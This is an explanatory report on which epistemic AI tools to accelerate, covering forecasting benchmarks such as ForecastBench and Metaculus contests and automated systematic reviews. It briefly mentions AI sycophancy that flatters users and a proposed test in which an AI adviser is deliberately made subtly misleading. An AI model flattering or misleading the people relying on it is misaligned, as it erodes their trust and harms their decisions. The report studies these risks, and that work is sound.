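# Choosing which epistemic AI applications to accelerate first

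## What these AI tools are and how to compare them

Epistemic AI applications are AI tools that help people work out what is true, what is likely to happen and what they can agree on. Most consist of a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, and a scaffold, which is a program that directs the model's searches, steps and sub-agents on a particular task. Some writers use "epistemic" only for tools that deal with facts and predictions, and call tools for reaching agreement "coordination" tools. The wider sense is more useful for deciding which tools to accelerate first, because a funder or a programmer with a year to work has to choose among both kinds.

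This report is about which epistemic AI tools to accelerate first. Accelerating a tool here means deliberately making it available, or widely used, earlier than it otherwise would be.

### The six candidates

Six kinds of tool compete for the effort:

- Forecasting systems: a user enters a question about a future event, worded so that someone can later settle it, and gets back a probability or a numerical estimate, often with reasons.
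- Research synthesis tools: a user asks something that a body of published work bears on, and gets back a written answer that draws the studies together and cites them.
- Fact-checking tools: a user submits a claim and gets back a judgement on whether the available sources support it.
- Argument mapping tools: a user pastes in an essay or a debate and gets back its premises, its conclusions and the links between them, with gaps and errors marked.
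- Negotiation support tools: each party describes in private what it wants and what it would give up, and all of them get back a draft agreement they might accept.
- Consensus-finding tools: the members of a group write down their opinions and get back a statement that as many of them as possible can endorse.

The categories on the list overlap. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for grant applications from a large philanthropic funder, describes a fact-checker as a tool that searches for sources on a claim, then traces those sources back to their own sources. A similar tool, the fact-tracer, reports where a claim first appeared and leaves the verdict to the reader. The call also includes a tool that reads a debate between two people and suggests bets they could make with each other. This tool takes the same input as an argument mapper, but its output is questions for a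 forecasting system.

In this debate, forecasting mostly means judgemental forecasting, which is making estimates that can't simply be computed from a large table of past data. Weather services and trading firms can often compute their forecasts that way, but nobody can simply compute the chance that two governments will sign a treaty on AI by a given date.

Negotiation support and consensus-finding are easy to confuse. A negotiation tool works on the parties' interests and produces a deal. Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that human negotiators often redraft a proposal only a few times, and may limit the number of parties, because each round takes so much time and effort. In her sketch of what such a tool might add, each party has an AI delegate that knows its preferences. The delegates try a great many proposals among themselves,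 then ask their humans to accept or reject the result.

A consensus-finding tool takes people's opinions and produces a text. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the best-known one, the Habermas Machine, and presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The machine drafts several possible group statements from the participants' written opinions. As *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* explains, it then predicts how each participant would rank the drafts and returns the draft that wins a simulated election. The participants criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

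### Why the order of arrival matters

The idea behind this is differential technology development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. A post announcing the paper *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) credits the concept to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The paper starts from climate policy, where governments limit a harm by bringing low-emission technologies forward. It sets two conditions for using the approach elsewhere: someone has to foresee what a technology will do, and someone has to be able to change when it arrives. The paper concludes that both are sometimes possible, which is probably an appropriately modest claim.

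In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that small speed-ups can matter, partly because they can change whether a tool arrives before the danger it addresses. Suppose a dangerous AI capability will arrive in twelve months, and a tool for checking compliance with a safety agreement in fourteen. Speeding up the tool by three months would put it a month ahead of the danger, while a one-month speed-up would still leave it late. They also note that when AI improves quickly, a tool that lags the frontier by a few months may be much weaker. Having the tool earlier also leaves time to build other systems on top of it.

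*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives an example from medicine. According to the guide, researchers had proved the mRNA technology behind the COVID-19 vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines came only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. The example slightly overstates the case for accelerating AI tools, because software needs no clinical trials and so normally has a shorter delay to cut.

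Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine bringing a key application forward by decades. Efforts to accelerate products with obvious commercial value may bring them forward by weeks or a few months. The gain may be many months or even years for products that investors overlook or that are hard to picture in advance.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives good reasons to doubt even that much. Philanthropic money may only displace commercial money that was already coming. Automation may later make the same work trivially easy to repeat. A new generation of models may make the work useless, as deep learning did to older translation software. Forethought answers that a speed-up can still be worthwhile if it comes at a crucial moment, even if its effect soon disappears, or if its benefits compound for a while. Builders should therefore prefer work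 that stays useful for longer, such as a good dataset rather than a scaffold tuned to this year's model.

Slowing down the dangerous technology would change the order just as well. Forethought still includes this among its approaches, but prefers speeding up the protective technology because a single team can do that without anyone else's consent. A delay usually needs wide agreement and fails if one developer carries on.

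According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026), the main obstacle to these tools two years earlier was the quality of the underlying models. By 2026, many useful tools could run on existing models, and what was scarcer was serious effort to build them. As AI takes over more of the research and programming, Forethought expects the obstacles to change again, to include computing power, public trust and ground truth (known correct answers for scoring outputs).

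### A common starting point

Most of the recent discussion refers back to a March 2025 Forethought paper by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. They sort helpful AI applications into three clusters. Epistemic applications help people see challenges coming and plan for them. Coordination-enabling applications help groups with different interests act together. Risk-targeted applications deal with a specific danger, for example by automating AI safety research or watching for new pathogens.

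The three clusters are based on a simple account of what it takes to get through a crisis. People have to identify the challenge and a strategy for it, coordinate on the strategy, and then implement it. The authors say the division is not definitive. In conversation, Vaintrob called the risk-targeted group "slightly the cop-out cluster", because it includes anything that automates work someone already thinks is important.

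The paper lists forecasting, fact-checking and AI for philosophy as examples in the epistemic cluster, and automated negotiation in the coordination cluster. It doesn't list research synthesis or argument mapping, but both fit the epistemic cluster. Consensus-finding goes with negotiation, and Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) likewise puts "fast facilitation", a tool that shows a group where it agrees and disagrees, under coordination. None of these six applications (leaving aside AI for philosophy and fast facilitation) is risk-targeted. They improve decisions in general, but may not improve the ones that matter for AI risk.

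80,000 Hours drew heavily on the paper for its own guide but came out more cautious. It tells people who are choosing a project to look for three things:

- the market gives companies too little reason to build the tool;
- the work is unlikely to drive the development of other, dangerous AI capabilities;
- the tool is more useful for good purposes than for harmful ones, or resists misuse.

Tools in the same category can have different results on the market test, as forecasting shows. Traders will pay for price forecasts, so systems that make them will probably be built without help, but there is much less commercial pressure to forecast other things. On dangerous capabilities, 80,000 Hours thinks a fact-checker is much safer to build than a tool that relies on strategic planning or persuasion.

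The two organisations also differ on how many people should do this work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested that perhaps 30% of people in the existential-risk field should already be focusing on such applications, and that the share could reasonably pass one half later. 80,000 Hours would like to see a few hundred "particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial" people do this work, who could prepare the way for others if the area proves worthwhile. Its reasons are that nobody is sure which projects will help, some could do harm, and there are few ready-made jobs.

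The figures are hard to compare directly. The gap between them depends on the size of the field, since three hundred people would be 30% of a field of a thousand. Forethought's share also includes risk-targeted work that 80,000 Hours leaves to its other guides. But 80,000 Hours describes Forethought as more optimistic, and says that it may be underrating the area.

### Four criteria

Comparing the six candidates takes criteria that apply to all of them. Four do most of the work.

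Neglectedness is how little money and talent a tool would attract without deliberate support. Coefficient Giving expects AI companies to reduce gross factual errors on their own, because customers notice them, but to leave many subtler errors and biases that don't hurt sales. Market pressure may even increase sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with and flattering its user, because people like mild flattery. Lukas Finnveden applied a similar test earlier in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), advising against projects that industry already has huge incentives to pursue and improvements that more computing power would bring by default.

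Verifiability is how easily, quickly and objectively someone can check a tool's output. AI systems became good at programming partly because a program either works or fails. Forecasts are fairly easy to score once the event has happened. It is far harder to tell whether a conceptual explanation has clarified a problem or merely satisfied the reader, as Forethought notes in its 2026 article. Verifiability can also vary within a single tool, since a forecast for next month can soon be checked but one for 2060 can't be checked for decades.

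Dual-use potential is the extent to which a tool can be used for harm as well as good. A system that helps rival states reach a treaty could also help a small group organise against everyone else. Spillover into dangerous AI capabilities is a separate harm from misuse, and a full assessment would subtract both from the tool's benefits.

Relevance to decisions about AI risk is how much a tool would improve the choices of people who can raise or lower that risk, such as executives at AI companies and the officials who write regulations and treaties. Finnveden thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", since hardly anyone in power wants one, so relevance might deserve a lot of weight. He says his estimate of that risk would more than halve if he expected people to hold well-calibrated beliefs about it, though this is his personal judgement and he gives no calculation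 for it. A tool can cover an important subject and still score low on relevance. Coefficient Giving uses the example of an election, where a change in a candidate's chance of winning from 45% to 60% is important but gives most people no reason to act differently.

A rough formula shows how the criteria combine:

value ≈ importance of the decisions improved × chance of use × time gained − harm from misuse

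"Importance" here means how much better decisions would turn out for each month the tool is in use, which depends partly on the tool's relevance to AI risk. Neglectedness largely determines how much time is gained by accelerating a tool, because there is little to gain if a company is about to release the same product. Verifiability makes people more likely to use a tool, since a track record gives them reason to trust it, and also makes the tool easier to improve. Dual-use potential determines how much harm the tool could do.

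Suppose we compare two tools using invented numbers. A forecasting system would improve decisions by 10 units a month if used, has a 50% chance of being used, and arrives two months early. Its expected benefit is 10 units, or 9 after subtracting 1 for misuse. A negotiation tool would improve more important decisions by 20 units a month, has only a 20% chance of being used, and arrives six months early because few people were building it. Its expected benefit is 24 units, or 16 after subtracting 8 for misuse, so it ranks above the forecasting system. If its chance of being used were only 10%, the benefit would fall to 12, but the harm may well stay at 8, since people with bad intentions can adopt a tool that foreign ministries ignore. That would leave 4 units, fewer than the forecasting system's 9.

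Nobody has measured numbers like these for any of the six tools. The formula also treats every month as equal, but six months gained help little if they end before the decision that matters. The formula is useful for locating disagreements, because two people who rank the tools differently can use it to find out whether they differ over adoption, say, or over misuse.

### Who takes part, and where they differ

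Research institutes such as Forethought make many of the arguments about what to prioritize. Philanthropic funders decide much of what gets built, and their plans can change quickly. Coefficient Giving's funding call offered about $8–10 million for AI forecasting and tools for sound reasoning. It closed in early February 2026, and later that month the funder announced it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes key forecasting grants through other funds. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* took a more hands-on approach in 2025, paying stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work on pilot tools for epistemics and coordination.

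Forecasting organisations routinely score predictions for accuracy. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes how Metaculus, which runs a public forecasting platform, compared AI systems with its best human forecasters over four quarterly tournaments. Start-ups such as FutureSearch, which uses AI for forecasting and other hard questions, build and sell their own tools. AI companies make the general models that nearly everyone else depends on. They also make tools that compete directly with the specialised ones, and these include OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's "deep research" products, which read many sources and write up what they find.

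These groups disagree on five points. The first is whether to prefer tools whose output anyone can check or tools that nobody else will pay for. The second is how great the danger of misuse is for each tool. The third is which tools would change what companies and governments decide about AI risk. The fourth is AI timelines, meaning how soon AI will match or surpass people at most intellectual work, because a short timeline favours different tools from a long one. The fifth is whether some of the tools need others to exist first.

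## The case for forecasting systems first

In the late 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political and economic experts for predictions that could later be checked. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the experts did barely better than chance. Because credentials were a poor guide to accuracy, Tetlock had to judge forecasters by their scores. He later found a small group of people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, and called them superforecasters.

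People who want to accelerate forecasting systems first argue that a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any claim, and that most readers can't tell a good justification from a bad one. But anyone can score a forecast, and someone who can't follow the system's reasoning can use a public record of a few hundred scores to decide how far to trust it.

Lukas Finnveden made a version of this argument for Forethought in 2024. He wants AI systems to start building a track record early, because it would help people judge later whether to trust the systems and the organisations running them. He also suspects that people invest more readily in a new method while they still expect it to support their beliefs, and may oppose it once it has contradicted those beliefs.

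Scores are also useful for training. Finnveden proposes having some AI systems write questions about future events, others forecast the answers, and others look up what happened. This could produce far more practice material than human question-writers can. It would also benefit from growing computing power, so a new generation of models is less likely to make the work useless.

Human forecasters have offered scored predictions for years, but few institutions use them. Finnveden guesses that forecasting techniques never gave outsiders enough of an advantage to displace experienced professionals, and that professions change their habits slowly. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, partly because developers already measure AI systems numerically.

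In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts more weight on convenience. Consulting human superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. He also thinks a single AI product could earn a reputation like the election forecaster Nate Silver's, and that everyone could then consult it. These are guesses about psychology, and Alexander doubts that AI forecasts will do much for public policy.

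Harford points out that Tetlock and two colleagues found taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised, presumably because good forecasting requires an open mind. People who buy forecasts instead of making their own don't get this practice in being open-minded.

### How an AI forecaster works

Alexander tested a system from the start-up FutureSearch by asking about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. His question and a few other systems show the usual steps, although a modern system may go back and forth between them:

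1. **Clarify the question.** Nobody can score "will the project succeed?", so Alexander asked whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040.
2. **Search.** Within two minutes the system had started three sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model working on parts of the problem, and had read 16 websites. One sub-agent was checking whether air-cleaning technology could spread to ordinary homes.
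3. **Find base rates.** A base rate is how often similar things have happened before. Here the system noted that fifty years of work on cold vaccines had failed.
4. **Imagine both outcomes.** Metaculus instructs its in-house bots to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one route to "no" and one route to "yes". The instructions remind them that the world usually changes slowly.
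5. **Revise the estimate.** The agent in Murphy (2026), *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, starts at 50%. After each search it updates a short note containing its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. It stops after ten steps at most.
6. **Combine several estimates.** Murphy runs the whole process five times and averages the answers, because different early searches lead to different evidence. Cassi AI, another forecasting company, collects forecasts from several models and has a further model review their reasoning.
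7. **Adjust the result.** Murphy's agent never submits a probability below 2% or above 98%, which limits the damage from a confident mistake.

FutureSearch's system gave a forecast of 7% after five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she interpreted the ambiguous wording. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and nobody can score them until 2040.

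It's hard to say which steps matter most. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in an autumn 2025 survey of bot-makers, 40% of the top 15 prize-winners calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7% of the lower half of winners. But better builders may do more of everything, so the base rates may not explain their success. Murphy ran a cleaner test by removing the running note and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. The note clearly improved accuracy with two of Google's Gemini models but had no measurable effect with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so a technique that helps one model may not help another.

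### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Here is an invented record of four forecasts:

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | happened (1) | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
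| 30% | didn't happen (0) | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 10% | didn't happen (0) | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 60% | didn't happen (0) | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.50, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of 0.125. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The score also rewards honesty, because a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she correctly believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100%, it worsens to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

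Some leaderboards convert the score into a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50. The record in the table would score about 65.

Comparing two forecasters is harder than scoring one because some questions are much easier than others. Murphy estimates that differences in question difficulty account for 62% of the variation in performance. A fair comparison therefore requires either giving everyone the same questions or correcting for difficulty.

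### Likely parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs an ongoing test called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions about future events. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

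In October 2025, superforecasters were still more accurate than the best language model. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). The institute's trend line at the time projected parity in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

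Parity seems to have come a few months before that central estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) ranked Cassi's system first among the AI entries and found it statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would give the superforecasters a lead at least this large about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. By October, according to Harford, the best AI systems scored 68.8 on the index and superforecasters 68.9, while ordinary people averaged 62.8.

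The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The AI systems have been answering different questions since then. The institute corrects for differences in question difficulty but says the correction becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally do better by working in teams and revising as news comes in. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer. The point about teams still seems right, and adjusting for question difficulty can't correct for the lack of teamwork.

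### Does the AI beat the market price?

For each market question, forecasters receive a recent price from the question's source platform. The price is already a good forecast, so a system can score well by repeating it. Good Judgment notes that one model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, measured how much information forecasters add to the market price, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of 527 entries would look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each does significantly better than the market if tested alone. Other people had singled out those two before the analysis, which is some reason to take their results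 seriously.

The test is slightly harsh because it compares forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, while the price given in the question was ten days older and a little less accurate. A simpler comparison with the older price gives a similar result, since three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than someone who copied it.

Dominus also reports that the institute's own baseline models score 51.5 on the index when they aren't given the price, barely above the 50 they would get by answering 50% to every question. With the price they score 68.1, but they would score 70.9 by submitting it unchanged. These models can't search the news, so a full forecasting system's score would probably fall less without the price.

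Murphy's results fit this pattern. His agent significantly beat a simple baseline that used market prices for market questions and base rates for dataset questions. The clear gains were on the dataset questions, while its lead on market questions was too small to distinguish from chance.

The *Financial Times* found something similar when it tested an AI system on forecasts of the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment reports that the AI matched the market and, by its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based indicators. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the same kind of decision.

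AI forecasters may therefore add little accuracy where an active market exists, although some start-ups report large trading profits. The case for accelerating them rests more on the many questions that no market covers.

### Live contests on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Its FutureEval tournament compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots so the bots can't copy them.

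In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus then combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and scored the teams against each other. In the table, a score of zero would mean a draw, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

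| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The spring figure has a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have been slightly ahead. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

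The summer gap was smaller still, at 0.26 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for this gap, so two equally good teams would usually finish at least that far apart. The result doesn't prove that the teams are equal, but any real difference is probably small compared with the 20-point gap a year earlier.

Individual Pros still have an edge over bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. Bots score much better in a good team than alone. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros in spring. Adding weak bots undoes this gain, and a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

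FutureEval doesn't fully address Good Judgment's objection about teamwork, because its "team" is a statistical combination of separate forecasts. That combination may be less accurate than a joint forecast by ten people who have debated the question thoroughly.

The Metaculus Cup is more open, and anyone can compete against the bots on about fifty questions a season. In the spring 2026 Cup, humans took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. But on 20 August, eight days before the autumn Cup opened, a bot called laertes led with 661 points. The best human, benshindel, had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places.

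Those summer standings come from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen but warns against reading too much into the standings. He compares the Cups to exhibition matches. With only about fifty questions, luck can decide the order at the top, and FutureEval is the better test of whether bots have caught up. By November, Alexander (2026) was nonetheless citing the Cup and ForecastBench in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

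### Backtests and leaked answers

Live contests are slow because the events have to happen first. Developers often use backtests instead, in which they ask the system about past events and try to restrict it to information from before the outcome. A developer can then test hundreds of changes in a week.

The restriction is hard to enforce. The model may have learned the outcome in training, or a search may return an old article that someone updated later. Telling the model to disregard what it learned doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, which found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to do this.

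Several early announcements of superhuman forecasting rested on backtests. According to the synthesis, the most careful one was for the AIA Forecaster, which had a Brier score of 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111. Its developers acknowledged that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. They also tested it live against market prices, but 64 questions were too few to show a difference.

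To keep out information from after the forecast date, Murphy filters searches by date, has a second model look for leaks, cuts off data series at that date and blocks websites that announce the answers. A check afterwards still found later information in 1.5% of the results the agent kept. That rate is low, but an agent may read many results for each question. If it read thirty, and leaks occurred independently, about 36% of questions would have at least one. Many leaks would be irrelevant to the answer, but a few relevant ones could decide a close comparison.

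This objection applies to Murphy's figures and to the *Financial Times* test, although the newspaper took precautions. The live results from ForecastBench and Metaculus deserve much more weight because the objection doesn't apply to them.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

People making decisions often want to know what will happen if they do something. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming another occurs, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election.

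AI systems that do well on ordinary forecasting questions may still make poor conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year before his November 2026 article and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters. The institute is working on a better measurement.

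Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know about causes. In Alexander's example, a voter asks whether a bad economy is more likely next year if the opposition wins this year's election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy now helps the opposition win and then continues. The current state of the economy is a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect.

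Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad this year, and the election result has no effect on it:

- If the economy is bad, the opposition wins 80% of the time, and the economy is still bad next year 70% of the time.
- If the economy is good, the opposition wins 40% of the time, and the economy turns bad next year 20% of the time.

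The chance of a bad economy is then 53% after an opposition victory and 32.5% after a government victory. A perfect conditional forecaster would report both figures, and a voter could easily conclude from them that the opposition harms the economy.

One remedy is to make separate forecasts for each state of the economy. In this example, the chance of a bad economy next year is 70% in one state and 20% in the other, whoever wins, so the apparent effect disappears. Real questions have more confounders, and ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations. Human forecasters couldn't work through them all, but an AI system could do so with some extra computing. According to Alexander, at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the system omits an important confounder.

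Causal forecasts are difficult to check because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, repeating this many times to find the range of outcomes with and without the change. That gives them known answers for scoring ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts. Real societies are harder to predict than a game, so the useful finding would be how much accuracy drops from one kind of forecast to another. Whether the drop is similar in the real world is an open question.

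### Questions beyond a year

Nearly all the good evidence on forecasting accuracy concerns events within a few months. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden explains why accuracy at that range may not carry over to longer-range forecasts, and sketches how three kinds of forecaster could build on each other.

A short-horizon forecaster predicts things like tomorrow's news. AI systems can write and settle enormous numbers of questions about such events, so a model can learn from practice even if nobody can explain the habits it picks up.

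There is less data for events one to twelve months away. Finnveden expects developers to test different reasoning strategies in different systems, then teach models the ones that work. Medium-horizon forecasters could also use forecasts from short-horizon systems, whose reliability would be well known.

Outcomes come too slowly to train a long-horizon forecaster, which predicts events more than a year away, so people would have to judge its reasoning instead. Finnveden suggests using medium-horizon questions to learn which arguments tend to lead to accurate forecasts. People should be able to understand the lessons, such as how far to trust arguments from analogy, because nobody could tell whether an unexplained trick still works for forecasts twenty years ahead.

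He adds two tests. In one, a team deliberately makes an AI adviser subtly misleading to see whether the people relying on it notice. If they accept terrible forecasts about the coming months, they could hardly expect to catch bad advice about the coming decades. The other test requires a capable model trained on nothing from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years, which could then "forecast" events historians already know. The longest versions would need large amounts of artificial training text, and the models writing that text might accidentally include modern knowledge.

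The argument from track records is incomplete because a record on short questions is good evidence about other short questions, but weaker evidence about slow or unprecedented changes. For example, Alexander asked two systems how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by verification of data centres. They gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He rejected these estimates because he considered such a treaty unlike anything the systems have a record on, though he admitted that doing so the first time they conflicted with his view was "a bad look". AI progress is also hard to forecast, and Alexander links to Benjamin Todd's long list of forecasts that went wrong.

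### Whether accuracy stops near the human level

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue against worrying about superintelligence in the near term, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams. Their reason, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, is that some error is irreducible because outcomes depend partly on chance, and skilled people may already be close to the best possible accuracy.

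If the available information makes an event 70% likely, the best possible forecast is 70%. Its expected Brier score is the 0.21 calculated earlier, and more intelligence can't improve on that.

More information can lower the best expected score, however. If a forecaster discovers a fact that raises the chance to 90%, the score falls to 0.09. De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do, since he might need a week to match half an hour of its work. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters to learn the Pope's travel plans. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that most geopolitical uncertainty would remain after all that reading, but nobody knows how much would.

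The results so far fit both views, because bots would draw with the Pros whether they had reached a ceiling near the human level or were about to pull ahead. Alexander disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan on most things but has found no decisive answer to their prediction. In July 2026 he expected another year of results to give a good idea of who is right, and two years to settle it.

The case for accelerating forecasting systems does not depend heavily on whether they can outperform superforecasters. Most people and organisations will never hire superforecasters, so a system that was only as accurate, for a few dollars a question, would still be a large improvement on what they use now.

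## The case for research synthesis tools, and how crowded the area is

FutureSearch's system cited 212 sources for its forecast about respiratory infections. Few people read that much before making a decision, even when plenty of relevant research exists. A doctor choosing a treatment or an official drafting a safety rule mostly relies on somebody else's summary, and for many questions no summary exists.

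Medicine has the most developed remedy, the systematic review. A team decides in advance which studies will count, gathers all of them and works out what they show together. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026) explain in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* that most clinical guidelines are based on such a review. But a review often takes more than a year, so some of its evidence may be out of date by the time the review is published.

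People who want to accelerate research synthesis tools hope the tools will produce something close to a systematic review of any subject researchers have studied, within hours. They add that a good synthesis helps other tools, since a forecasting system needs base rates and a fact-checker needs to know what most of the evidence supports. But mistakes in a synthesis would also spread to those tools, because a forecast based on a misread literature will probably be wrong too.

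### From a question to a cited summary

Suppose a health service asks whether text-message reminders lower blood pressure in patients who forget their tablets. A full synthesis takes six steps, and errors can enter at each one:

1. Plan the review. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system whose first agent sets out which patients, comparisons and outcomes count. Users can edit the plan. If it's too narrow, every later step will inherit the gap.
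2. Search. Another agent turns the plan into a database query, which will miss studies that use unexpected words or sit in databases the tool can't open.
3. Screen the results. The tool goes through thousands of titles and abstracts, then the full text of the likely ones. Someone can still drop a wrongly kept study later, but a wrongly rejected one rarely comes back.
4. Extract the data, such as the number of patients and the change in blood pressure. People make mistakes here too. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research that found errors in about 15% of the items human reviewers extract, though most are minor.
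5. Weigh the evidence. The tool judges how far to trust each study, then combines the results. AutoSynthesis uses language models for the reading and ordinary code for the statistics.
6. Write the conclusion, with citations. The text may overstate the evidence, or cite a source that doesn't support the sentence.

The "deep research" products of the large AI companies search, read, look for gaps and search again before writing a report. They usually do this without a written rule for which studies to include.

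A small slip early on can change the answer. The simplest standard method of combining studies gives more weight to the more precise ones:

combined effect = Σ (effect ÷ SE²) ÷ Σ (1 ÷ SE²)

SE is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in a study's estimate. Say a large trial found that reminders lowered blood pressure by 1 point (SE 1), and a small one found 6 points (SE 2). The weights (1/SE²) are 1 and 0.25, so the combined effect is (1 + 1.5) ÷ 1.25 = 2 points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.8, which excludes zero, so the effect is statistically significant. If the screening step misses the small trial, the estimate falls to 1 point, with an interval from about −1 to 3, and the effect is no longer statistically significant.

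### Automated reviews tested against Cochrane's

Cochrane, an international network of researchers, publishes systematic reviews that many people treat as the gold standard, so developers often test their tools against them. The strongest results come from otto-SR, a system that automates screening, data extraction and bias assessment. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares it with graduate-level researchers on screening (32,357 search results from five reviews) and data extraction (4,495 data points from seven reviews).

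| Task | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible studies rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data points extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

At these rates, if a search returned 10,000 records and 50 were eligible, otto-SR would keep about 48 of the eligible records and the human researchers about 41. Each would also keep roughly 200 ineligible records.

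The developers then used otto-SR to redo and update all twelve Cochrane reviews in one issue, which took two days. Cao estimates the equivalent human effort at about 12 work-years in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a conference abstract from May 2026. The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost one.

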